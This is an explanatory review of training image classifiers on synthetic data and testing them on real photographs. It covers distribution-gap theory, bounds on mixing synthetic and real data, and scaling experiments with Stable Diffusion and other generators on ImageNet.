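# Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones: what the mismatch costs, and when better-designed data beats more data

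## Synthetic training images and the gap to real ones

A synthetic image comes from a graphics program, a procedure or a generative model instead of a camera. Computer vision researchers use synthetic images to train models that will later work on photographs, such as classifiers that name the main object in a picture or detectors that mark where objects are. They do this mostly because it costs less. People have to find or take every photograph and label it, and hand labelling may be impractical for rare defects or exact three-dimensional positions. A generator (whatever produces the images, from a renderer to a text-to-image model) can keep producing labelled images as long as someone pays for the computing time. But these images differ from photographs, sometimes in ways no person would notice, and a model trained on them learns the differences along with the content.

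### Why the test uses real photographs

Training a classifier means adjusting a neural network's weights until it labels most of a set of labelled examples correctly. A large network can memorize those examples, so good results on them prove little. The aim is generalization, meaning good results on images outside the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) expresses this aim in terms of the population loss, which is the probability that the model mislabels an image drawn at random from the distribution P it has to work on. Nobody can write P down, so researchers estimate the loss on a held-out test set. With 10,000 test images from P, the measured accuracy is within about one percentage point of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

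That reasoning holds only if the test images come from P. If the model is meant for photographs, P is a distribution of photographs, while the synthetic training images come from a different distribution, Q. Testing on held-out synthetic images would measure the error under Q, and a classifier could do very well on them by exploiting a quirk of the generator that photographs don't have. The difference between Q and P is the distribution gap, also called distribution shift or domain gap.

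Most of the classification experiments use ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Its makers gathered candidate images through web searches and paid people to check whether each one showed the class. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. Most studies report accuracy on the validation photographs because the organizers kept the test labels hidden.

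Four further test sets measure how well a model performs when the photographs change. For one of them, ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. They attributed most of the drop to a distribution gap rather than to years of tuning on the old test set, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models lost less accuracy. Accuracy can therefore differ by more than ten points between two sets of real photographs, even when both are collected using the same procedure.

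The other three are out-of-distribution test sets, whose images differ in kind from ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, toys, cartoons and embroideries, in 200 classes. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. That network therefore scores low by construction, but DenseNet-121, a different network, also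 classified only about 2% correctly, while the graduate students who built the set reached roughly 90%.

### Where the images and their labels come from

In graphics rendering, a designer writes a scene as a program with geometry, materials, lights and a camera, and a renderer computes the picture. Because the position of every object is an input to the program, the image comes with exact labels for class, outline, depth at each pixel and orientation in space. The drawbacks, according to *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026), are that somebody has to supply the 3D models and that the images contain only the variation somebody modelled. Domain randomization makes that variation extremely wide, so that real images fall inside it. A related method starts from a real photograph and simulates a physical process on it, such as the bleeding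 of green dye in early colour plates, to produce perfectly aligned clean and damaged versions of the same picture.

Most procedural patterns don't depict anything. In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) used formulas to generate both fractals and their category labels. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) lists other abstract images that people have used to train vision models, including contours, wave patterns and structured noise. The labels don't correspond to real objects such as school buses, so these images are used to prepare a network for a later task. The distinction between procedural patterns and rendering is loose, though. *SimpleProc* (2026) uses a few simple rules to build whole 3D scenes, with their exact geometry as the labels.

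A generative model learns from photographs how to produce new images. The prompt also serves as the label, so an image generated from the prompt "school bus" is labelled "school bus". *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main advantages of the method, because nobody has to label the images separately. But the label is wrong if the image does not match the prompt, and a prompt does not give an object's outline. Sinha and colleagues describe a pipeline that recovers outlines afterwards with a segmentation model. This worked for compact pits in metal but failed for thin, faint scratches.

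Most text-to-image models in this literature are diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise of random strength to captioned pictures and adjust a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, using the prompt as an input throughout. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model used in many of the experiments, works on a compressed version of the image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, the denoising network runs for 50 steps by default, and a decoder turns the result into pixels (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022, *Fake it till you make it*).

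One setting matters more than the rest for training data. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the caption at random during training, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, c the prompt, ε the predicted noise and w the guidance strength. At w = 0 the prompt has its ordinary influence. A larger w pushes each picture further in the direction in which the prompt changes the prediction, so single pictures match the prompt better but the set varies less. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale corresponds to 1 + w and defaults to 7.5. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) confirms that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces less varied pictures as the scale rises from 3.5 to 7.5. A high scale makes sense for a user who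 wants one good picture, but it is often a poor choice for generating a million training images. Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered the scale to 2.0 and accepted slightly rougher pictures in return for more variety.

Researchers first made synthetic training images by rendering them, for tasks such as optical flow (estimating the motion of each pixel), where labelling by hand is most laborious. Later they used generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. With BigGAN, one such network, Besnier and colleagues imitated ten ImageNet classes, and Li and colleagues made five labelled images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. After Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, a class name was enough to generate images of that class, and Sariyildiz and colleagues generated a full-size synthetic version of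 ImageNet. Generators have since become much better at following prompts, but in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained on images from newer models, prompted with class names, tend to do worse on real photographs.

### Three ways to use them

Synthetic images can be used in place of photographs labelled for the task. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on Stable Diffusion's output, and on real ImageNet photographs the right class was among its five best guesses 70.3% of the time. For a rough comparison, the best entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, which used photographs, reached 93%. The method still depends on real images, because Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of them with captions. Sariyildiz and colleagues therefore describe it as a kind of distillation, the transfer of knowledge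 from one model to another.

Synthetic images can also be combined with real ones in a mixed training set. Experiments can keep the size of the set fixed and replace real images with synthetic ones, which tests how far synthetic images can substitute for real ones. They can also keep all the real images and add synthetic ones to test whether the extra images contribute anything new. Adding images makes the training set larger, so a comparison has to account for the difference in size.

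Synthetic images can also be used for pretraining, in which the network trains on them first and then continues on real images. The second stage is called fine-tuning. The synthetic images need not look like the ones in the task at all, which is why fractals can be useful.

Sinha and colleagues compare all three uses on one small task, finding scratches on a glossy toy car. A detector trained only on rendered images scored clearly lower than one trained on the full real set. Training on renderings mixed with half of the real images worked better than training on the full real set. Pretraining on renderings and then fine-tuning on real images worked best, but with all the real images available, it beat mixing by 0.016 for one detector and 0.008 for another, on a precision score from 0 to 1. For this task, at least, including some real images mattered far more than whether they were mixed with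 the renderings or used after them.

### What the gap consists of

"Distribution gap" lumps together several faults that call for different repairs. Suppose a generator has to supply the class "school bus".

**Altered appearance.** A synthetic image can show the right object with unrealistic surfaces. A bus's paint may have a plastic sheen, for example, and the road beneath it may lack grain. In extreme cases, the image no longer looks like a photograph. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that images generated from the prompt "pirate ship" alone tended towards illustrations.

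**Missing kinds of image.** The buses in a synthetic training set may all be yellow, clean and seen from the side, while real test sets also include buses that are muddy, half hidden by a tree or photographed from behind through a wet windscreen. Even with better prompts, Stable Diffusion tended to put one large object in the middle of the frame, whereas ImageNet images have varied settings and often several objects.

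Synthetic images can include the right variations in the wrong proportions. Buses seen from behind, for example, might appear in one image in a thousand instead of one in five. In the industrial pipeline that Sinha and colleagues describe, the raw pool of generated defects was heavily skewed towards very small ones until a filter corrected it. Skewed proportions also encourage models to learn shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of ordinary photographs of cows in green pasture, where a model may answer "cow" because of the grass. A generator that nearly always puts cows on grass would strengthen that association.

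A flawless synthetic image can still have the wrong label. "Papillon" is a dog breed in ImageNet but also French for butterfly, and prompts with only the class name produced butterflies. Prompts that specified a background sometimes produced the background without the object.

Generating more images without changing the generator helps with some of these faults but not others. If the proportions are wrong, the experimenter can discard the surplus from a larger pool and still have enough of the rare kind. Reweighting can't help when a kind is missing altogether. When the generator produced butterflies for the dog breed "papillon", more images from the same prompt would only have reinforced the error, but adding "toy spaniel" to the prompt corrected it.

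*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures, density and coverage, that help to diagnose the gap. A network turns every image into a point in space, and each real image gets a sphere that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one synthetic image. Density is the number of spheres each synthetic image falls in, averaged over all the synthetic images and divided by k. If the real and synthetic distributions were identical, density would average 1 (it can go higher) and coverage would be close to 1, about 0.97 with k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind. The yellow, clean, side-on buses would give high density and low coverage, because they cluster around only a few real pictures. When both measures are low, the synthetic images have moved away from the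 real ones altogether. Neither measure depends on the labels, so over a whole dataset the mislabelled butterflies would count as good coverage of ImageNet's butterfly classes.

### More images or different ones

The value of more training images depends on how fast the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) falls as the dataset grows. Fan and colleagues use a simple form in which the loss L is proportional to (1/D)^k, where D is the number of training images and k is the scaling exponent (unrelated to the k of the neighbours above). On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −k. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured such lines for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. For real ImageNet photographs, they found an exponent of 0.309 for the error rate, so ten times as many images roughly halve the error. With an exponent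 of 0.1, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many images.

The line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. Below about 25 images per class, the networks of Hestness and colleagues did little better than guessing. For very large datasets, they expect the loss to level off at an irreducible error. A fuller formula is therefore L = A · D^(−k) + E, where A is a constant and E is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For a model trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones, E includes the loss caused by the distribution gap, and the error floor is the error on real images that more images from the same generator will not remove. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole line without making it steeper, and they suspected that a steeper line might need "adjustments to the data set".

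An extra hour of work or computing time can go into making more images or making different ones. The industrial pipeline above took roughly eight hours on a graphics processor to make 420 labelled defect images, so another hour would produce about fifty more of the same kind. The same hour could go into a better prompt, a lower guidance scale, a new camera angle in the renderer, or targeted generation, which chooses what to generate based on what the model lacks or what the test images look like. Finding out when each option is better requires a fair comparison, in which both get the same number of images, the same number of training steps or the same computing time.

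## What theory says about mismatch and the value of more examples

An invented example shows how a fixed distribution gap makes each further synthetic image worth less. Suppose a classifier trained on n real images has an error rate of 10/√n on real photographs, so that 10,000 images give an error of 0.10, while one trained on n synthetic images has an error rate of 0.08 + 10/√n. Error falls at the same rate for both as n grows, but the second classifier's error can't fall below 0.08, the generator's error floor. The last two columns of the table show a better generator, with a floor of 0.04.

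| Synthetic images | Error, gap 0.08 | Equivalent in real images | Error, gap 0.04 | Equivalent in real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.180 | 3,086 | 0.140 | 5,102 |
| 40,000 | 0.130 | 5,917 | 0.090 | 12,346 |
| 100,000 | 0.112 | 8,026 | 0.072 | 19,494 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.090 | 12,346 | 0.050 | 40,000 |
| unlimited | 0.080 | 15,625 | 0.040 | 62,500 |

With the larger gap of 0.08, a million synthetic images reduce the error to 0.09, the same as about 12,300 real images. An unlimited supply would match 15,625 real images. Over the first 10,000 synthetic images, it takes about three to replace one real image, but between 100,000 and a million it takes about 200. Halving the gap to 0.04 gives the same error of 0.09 with 40,000 synthetic images instead of a million. It also quadruples the maximum number of real images that synthetic images can replace, which is (10/gap)².

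The example assumes that the gap adds a fixed amount to the ordinary error at every dataset size and does not affect the speed of learning. Any of these assumptions may fail for an actual generator, and the formal results differ on these points.

### A bound on the error after a change of domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what has become the standard result. They had spam filters and product reviews in mind, and they write of a source domain, where labelled data is plentiful, and a target domain, where the classifier has to work. With synthetic images as the source and photographs as the target, their bound for a two-class classifier is:

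error on real images ≤ error on synthetic images + ½ · d + λ

This version leaves out a correction for estimating d from a limited sample.

More synthetic training images lower the error on synthetic images, towards the best that this type of classifier can do on them.

The divergence d measures how differently synthetic and real images can affect classifiers of the type in use. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of synthetic images and some fraction of real ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. Ben-David and colleagues preferred it to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of images. Nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes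 differences that could never affect the classifiers' outputs.

An experimenter can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones, adding its error rates on the two kinds, subtracting the sum from 1 and doubling the result. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it separates the images perfectly. This procedure estimates a simpler divergence that is never larger than d, so it can show that the gap is large but not that it is small.

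The last term, λ, is the lowest total of real and synthetic error that any single classifier of this type can reach. It is large when real and synthetic images require different answers. If the generator fills the class "papillon" with butterflies, λ rises because no classifier can be right about both the synthetic papillons and the real dogs.

Adding images from the same generator changes neither d nor λ, so the bound has a floor, as in the invented example. Only a different generator or a different type of classifier can lower that floor. The floor applies only to the bound, and the actual error can be far below it.

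The omitted correction depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of a given type can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 inputs, tiny by current standards, has a VC dimension of 1,601. Even for this classifier, the correction alone exceeds 1, an error rate of 100%, unless there are more than 700,000 unlabelled examples of each kind.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, training a classifier to recognize positive reviews of one kind of product and applying it to another. Their estimate of the divergence tracked the resulting loss well. But it did not predict the size of the error, since for two of the source domains it was, by itself, well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. They warn that the plotted bounds are not numerical proxies for the true error.

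### Adding synthetic images to a real training set

The same work covers training on a mixture, weighting the real and synthetic examples separately. The best weights depend on the number of real examples. Once that number reaches v/A², where v is the VC dimension and A is the total divergence (the sum of ½ · d, the correction and λ), the bound is lowest when the synthetic data gets no weight, even if the supply is infinite. With v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those in the review experiment, the threshold is about 3,130 real examples. The same calculation gives the 15,625 in the invented example, with 10 in place of √v and 0.08 in place of A.

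Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, derive a bound for a more specific case, in which the generator learns only from the classifier's own n real training images and then adds α synthetic images for each real one. They bound the excess risk, which is how far the classifier's error on real images lies above the lowest error that any classifier of the same type could reach. Leaving out constant factors, the excess risk is at most

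2α/(1+α) · M · d_TV + M · √( log(1/δ) / ((1+α)n) ) + stability terms + dependence term + training error

with probability at least 1 − δ. M is the largest possible loss on one image, which is 1 when the loss simply counts mistakes, and d_TV is the total variation distance between real and generated labelled images.

The d_TV term accounts for the mismatch between synthetic and real images. Its weight, 2α/(1+α), is 0 without synthetic images, 1 with one synthetic image per real one, and close to 2 when synthetic images far outnumber real ones. The square-root term shrinks as the total number of images, (1+α)n, grows, which is the ordinary benefit of a larger training set. The stability terms depend on how much the trained classifier can change when one training image changes. The dependence term accounts for the generator having learned from the same images as the classifier, and it disappears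 if the generator is independent of them.

If we ignore the stability terms, the training error and the constants, the sample-size term for 10,000 real images is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Adding 10,000 synthetic images lowers this term by about 0.003, to 0.007, but the mismatch adds d_TV to the bound. Unlimited synthetic images would remove the full 0.01 but add twice d_TV. The simplified bound therefore falls only if d_TV is small compared with 1/√n, here 0.01, and the dependence term is small as well. This is a strict requirement, because at a d_TV of 0.01, no one shown images one at a time, half of them real, could tell real from synthetic more than 50.5% of the time. With more real images, the generator has to match them even more closely before the bound improves. For the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, 1/√n is below 0.001.

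Kua and Song also show that the gain from synthetic images can't exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on the real images alone, which is how far its error rate is above that of the best possible classifier of its type. Suppose the classifier has a 6% error rate and the best of its type has 4%. Adding images to the training set doesn't change the type of classifier, so the error rate can't fall below 4% and the gain can't exceed two percentage points. This is a reason to expect little from synthetic data when a model already does nearly as well as it can. The argument doesn't require an estimate of the mismatch between synthetic and real images, and it applies equally to extra real images.

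The rest of the bound is much less informative about deep networks. When the loss counts mistakes, changing one training image can flip a prediction, so the only safe value for the stability constant is 1. With 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images, one of the stability terms is then at least 50 for any δ below about a third, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Such bounds are often vacuous for deep networks, meaning they permit every possible error rate. Kua and Song use theirs only to interpret trends, such as their finding that generators with a larger estimated gap tended to help less on five of six datasets.

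Even a tighter upper bound on error would not settle whether to add synthetic images. Suppose the bound is 0.30 for the real images alone and 0.35 for the mixture. The actual errors could still be 0.20 and 0.15, so a higher bound does not imply lower accuracy. When the bound falls, the size of the drop also does not predict how much accuracy will improve.

### Whether the generator covers the real images

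These bounds reduce the mismatch to a single distance. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, instead ask which real images the generator could ever produce. They consider two classes and assume that an image has the same correct label whether it is real or synthetic, so their results don't cover label errors such as the butterflies labelled as dogs.

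If the generator covers the whole real distribution, every kind of image that can occur in the real data can also occur in the synthetic data. The proportions may still be wrong, as with the buses seen from behind, which were 200 times as common in real images as in synthetic ones. If no other kind of image is more under-represented, the bound on the excess error grows by a factor of √200, or about 14. The bound still shrinks as the synthetic set grows, until the only error left is from the network's inability to represent the right answer. If the ratio of real to synthetic frequency has no upper limit and only its mean square is finite, the bound shrinks with half the exponent. In the formula L = A · D^(−k) + E, wrong proportions can raise A or lower k, but they add nothing to E if the network is flexible enough.

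A small simulation by Odunlami and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained networks on points from a disc and tested them on points from a ring inside it. Over 100 runs, the error fell at about the same rate as for networks trained on the ring itself, but varied much more from run to run when there were few training points. They conclude that synthetic datasets should be much larger than real ones. This makes sense when the generator covers the real images, because a larger set then contains more of the rare kinds of image.

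When the generator covers only part of the real distribution, the guarantee applies only to that part. On the rest, a sufficiently flexible model can be almost as wrong as possible while being almost perfect on synthetic images. Even with infinite synthetic data, we could not tell this model from a good one, because the two differ only on images the generator never produces. If the generator covers none of the real distribution, the model can be this wrong on all real images.

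Training may not find such a bad model, and the result depends on which images are missing. In another simulation, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the synthetic disc away from the real one. When they moved it across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training set and the error rose steeply towards chance. At one intermediate position, the best runs were still as accurate as possible, while the worst did no better than chance. When they moved the disc along the boundary instead, both classes stayed in the training set, and the typical error remained well below chance even after the discs no longer overlapped.

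A generator can show the right content and still cover none of the real distribution in this mathematical sense. This would happen if it produced buses from every angle and in every kind of weather, but left in every picture a faint trace that no photograph has.

A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that a flexible model trained on synthetic images will work on real ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how far images have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the top-left pixel has an even brightness value in every photograph and an odd value in every synthetic image, and the two sets are otherwise identical. Changing that pixel by one brightness step turns one set into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny. But no image belongs to both sets, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A flexible network could give the right answer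 whenever the pixel is odd and the wrong one whenever it is even, and tests on synthetic images would not reveal that it fails on every photograph.

A Lipschitz condition rules this out by limiting how much the network's output can change per unit of distance between two images. One brightness step then can't reverse a confident answer. Odunlami and colleagues impose such a limit on both the network and the true labelling rule. Each correctly classified synthetic image then has a region around it in which neither the network's answer nor the correct answer can change. The region is larger when the network is more confident and when its output changes more slowly. The excess error on real images is at most the share of real images outside all these regions, even if the generator never produces an image that could be real.

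This resembles the coverage measure of Naeem and colleagues, except that the spheres surround synthetic images and their size depends on the classifier. A second version of the result uses the Wasserstein distance again. It bounds the excess error by a constant times the square root of the sum of three terms: the network's inability to represent the right answer, a term that shrinks as the number of synthetic images grows, and the Wasserstein distance multiplied by a constant that grows with the Lipschitz limits. Stricter Lipschitz limits reduce the third term but make the network less able to represent the right answer.

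To see which case applies to current generators, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four recent text-to-image models recreated the pictures from the captions, 32,200 images in all. A detector built on a pretrained network told real from synthetic almost perfectly for every generator, although many of the images looked photorealistic to people. This suggests that the two distributions hardly overlap, but it can't prove it. It also puts d_TV close to 1, far above the 0.01 in the earlier calculation, so the bound of Kua and Song is useless for these images. But a detector can succeed using traces unrelated to cats or bears, so its results don't show how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

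The experimenters then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images they had deliberately mislabelled. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Testing only on synthetic images would not have revealed this failure. But they consider it almost certain that normal training would never produce such a network.

Ordinary training gave a much better result. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on synthetic images alone and compared their errors on held-out synthetic and real images. For each generator, the two errors rose and fell together, and a straight line accounted for up to 92% of the variation (r² = 0.92). The theory does not explain this. The researchers attribute it to the inductive biases of neural networks, their built-in tendency to learn some solutions and not others. The correlation makes synthetic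 tests a reasonable first guide to which networks will do better on photographs. But the two error rates may not be close, so measuring the real error still takes real images.

### How much synthetic data to mix in

Under the classical bounds for mixed training sets, the best number of synthetic images tends to be either zero or as many as possible. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for equally weighted examples. The bound is lowest with no synthetic images if the gap between synthetic and real data exceeds a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of real images, and with as many as possible if the gap is smaller. In practice, a moderate number of synthetic images often works best.

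They get an intermediate answer by simplifying the problem. They treat the synthetic supply as unlimited, which removes its sampling noise, and let it pull the model towards the generator's version of the truth with an adjustable strength. For kernel regression, a classical way of fitting smooth functions to data, the test error is then at most of the order of

(D + σ²) / (N · q²) + q^c · D

Here q is the ratio of synthetic to real data, D is the discrepancy between the generator and the truth, σ² is the noise in the real data, and c lies between 1.5 and 2 depending on how smooth the problem is. A higher ratio reduces the first part, because the model depends less on a few noisy real examples, and increases the second, because the model learns more of the generator's errors. As the ratio rises, the sum falls and then rises. If the generator is perfect (D = 0), the best ratio is unlimited.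 Otherwise, the best number of synthetic examples grows roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the number of real examples, so with sixteen times as many real examples the best ratio falls by about half. A second theorem gives a similar trade-off for more general models that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, using the Wasserstein distance to measure the gap.

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on the task of outlining lesions in brain MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They trained the segmentation network on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and added between 0.25 and 8 times as many synthetic slices from a diffusion model. The loss on 20 other real scans fell until there were about two synthetic slices for each real one, then rose. Adding more real scans helped throughout. To widen the gap between synthetic and real images, the researchers stopped the diffusion model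 before it had removed all the noise. Noisier images made the U-shaped loss curve sharper and lowered the best ratio of synthetic to real slices.

The shape of the curve supports the theory, but the ratio of 2 does not, because the formula's result depends on how the data are scaled. The formula gave a best ratio of 1.958 when the researchers calculated the variance from raw pixel values, but 0.12 when they first rescaled the data to unit variance, a routine step. They list this sensitivity as a limitation. The diffusion model was also trained on the remaining scans from the same source, which were not used to train the segmentation network, so some of the benefit may have come from those additional real scans.

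On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy kept improving as synthetic images were added from the generator closest to the real data. With worse generators, adding images brought diminishing returns or lowered accuracy. All of this concerns a single round of training, so it does not address model collapse, the decline that can follow when generators train repeatedly on generated output.

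A higher ratio does two things at once. It supplies more synthetic examples, and it gives the synthetic side more influence over the result. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, separate the two. By surrogate data they mean any data from a source other than the target distribution, whether synthetic or not. Their simplest case is estimating an average with d components from n real and m surrogate points. If every point counts equally, the expected squared error is

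(m/(n+m))² · Δ² + d/(n+m)

where Δ is the distance between the two true averages. Take n = 100, d = 10 and Δ² = 0.2 as an illustration. The real points alone give an error of 0.1. Adding 33 surrogate points lowers it to about 0.087, adding 100 brings it back to 0.1, and as their number grows further it approaches 0.2, twice the original error. The surrogate points do harm because they gradually outvote the real ones.

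The surrogate data can instead be given a fixed total weight, however many points there are. In the same illustration, the best weight for an unlimited surrogate supply is one third, which lowers the error to about 0.067. With the best weight, the error is always lower than with real data alone, even if the two averages are far apart. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When an average has three or more components, pulling its estimate towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces the expected error. The benefit is small for distant surrogate data, at about 1% when Δ² = 10.

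The bound of Ben-David and colleagues has a threshold beyond which the other source deserves no weight. The squared-error calculation has no such threshold because it treats the gap between the sources differently. In the bound, the error from the gap is proportional to the weight on the other source, so even a little weight on distant data may add more error than it removes. In the squared-error calculation, the error from the gap is proportional to the square of the weight, so a very small weight adds almost no error while still reducing the noise. The threshold is therefore a property of the bound and may not appear in real experiments.

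For more complicated models, Jain and colleagues propose an approximate scaling law:

excess error ≈ s² · F + [ s² · (S(m) − F)^(1/β) + (1 − s)² · R(n)^(1/β) ]^β

Here s is the total weight of the surrogate data, R(n) is the excess error after training on n real examples alone, and S(m) is the excess error on real data after training on m surrogate examples alone. S(m) approaches F as m grows, so F is the error floor minus the lowest achievable error. The exponent β is fitted to the results. An experimenter can train a few models on each source separately, fit the two curves, and use the formula to choose the weight and predict how much a larger surrogate set would help. The experimenter can also choose the weight by trying several values and comparing the results on held-out real data.

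The formula predicted the error of mixed training well in most of Jain and colleagues' tests, including one with CIFAR-10 as the real data and CIFAR-100, which shares no images or classes with it, as the surrogate. But apart from simulations, all the surrogate data came from real sources, such as other photographs, reviews or patients, so the tests don't show how well the formula works for generated images. The formula also assumes that errors fall with the same exponent on both sources. Jain and colleagues often measured somewhat different exponents. Using the one for real data worked reasonably well, but they expect the formula to fail if the two are far apart.

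## How accuracy grows as synthetic images are added

The theory allows for an error floor but gives no practical way to calculate it for an actual generator, so researchers have instead measured accuracy on real photographs as they add synthetic training images. The central experiment is still Fan and colleagues' 2023 study, which used up to 64 million images for classifiers and 371 million for models that learn from captions.

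### Choosing the images before adding more

Before varying the number of images, Fan and colleagues compared 54 ways of generating 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet's training set. They used Stable Diffusion and versions of two Google models, Imagen and Muse, with various guidance scales and eight kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt was the class name, such as "tench". Others added a dictionary definition or put the name into templates such as "a photo of the large tench". The most detailed prompts used a captioning model's descriptions of ImageNet's real training photographs, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish". These prompts therefore contain information about the poses and settings in those photographs.

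For each setting they trained the same network from scratch, a medium-sized vision transformer called ViT-B, and tested it on ImageNet's real validation photographs. They also measured two properties of the images. Recognizability is how reliably a classifier trained on real photographs identifies the intended class, on a scale from 0 to 1. Diversity is how widely the images of one class spread out in that classifier's feature space. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion:

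| Prompt | Guidance scale | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 2 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.8% |
| Class name | 7.5 | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.2% |
| Sentence from a language model | 2 | 0.315 | 0.850 | 38.4% |
| Caption of a real photograph | 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |
| Caption of a real photograph | 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4% |

With class names, the default guidance scale of 7.5 made the images easier to recognize but lowered accuracy by almost 17 points, because the images were too alike. Sentences from a language model gave the most varied images, but many of these no longer clearly showed the class. Captions did best because they added variety and kept the images almost as recognizable.

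Accuracy also depended on the generator. With caption prompts and the best guidance scale for each model, Imagen's images gave 61.5% accuracy, Stable Diffusion's 55.0% and Muse's 54.5%. Choosing a generator by Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, would have led to the wrong model, because Stable Diffusion scored 2.5 and Imagen 4.5, where lower is better. Across all these choices, accuracy ranged from about 26% to 61.5% with no increase in the number of images.

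### From 125,000 images to 64 million

Fan and colleagues then varied the number of images and fitted the straight line

log L = −k · log D + constant

where L is the loss on real photographs, D the number of training images and k the scaling exponent. The line fitted well from 125,000 to 4 million synthetic images. Better prompts and lower guidance made it steeper as well as lower, so they increased the value of each further image. But even the best setting gave a flatter line than real photographs did.

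Training lasted longer on larger sets, from 95,000 steps for one million images to 285,000 for four million, so the slope reflects both training length and the number of images. Real and synthetic sets of the same size got the same schedule, so the comparison between them is fair.

The accuracies on ImageNet-V2, the newer set of real photographs, show how much the settings matter. All the synthetic images here come from Stable Diffusion:

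| Training images | Real photographs | Class names, guidance 7.5 | Class names, guidance 2 | Captions, guidance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| 500,000 | 55.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| 1 million | 66.7% | 25.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| 4 million | – | 25.8% | 44.3% | 52.7% |
| 64 million | – | 26.9% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

At the default guidance scale, 64 million synthetic images gave lower accuracy than 125,000 photographs. With captions, 64 million synthetic images matched the accuracy of slightly fewer than 500,000 photographs.

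Training on images generated from class-name prompts gave 50% accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs with 2 million images and 54% with 64 million. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) list these figures in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, alongside 82.6% for their own model trained on 1.3 million real images. Using 32 times as many synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by four points, which was still more than 28 points below the model trained on real images. The exponent for the error rate, calculated from only those two synthetic-image results, is about 0.024, compared with the 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured for real ImageNet photographs. With an exponent of 0.024, halving the error would take trillions of times as many images.

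Beyond about 4 million images, the fitted line bends and the loss falls more slowly. Fan and colleagues suspected that ViT-B was too small to make use of so much data. With the larger ViT-L, the loss was lower and the line stayed roughly straight up to 8 million images. Network size therefore explains part of the bend, but the larger network delayed it only slightly.

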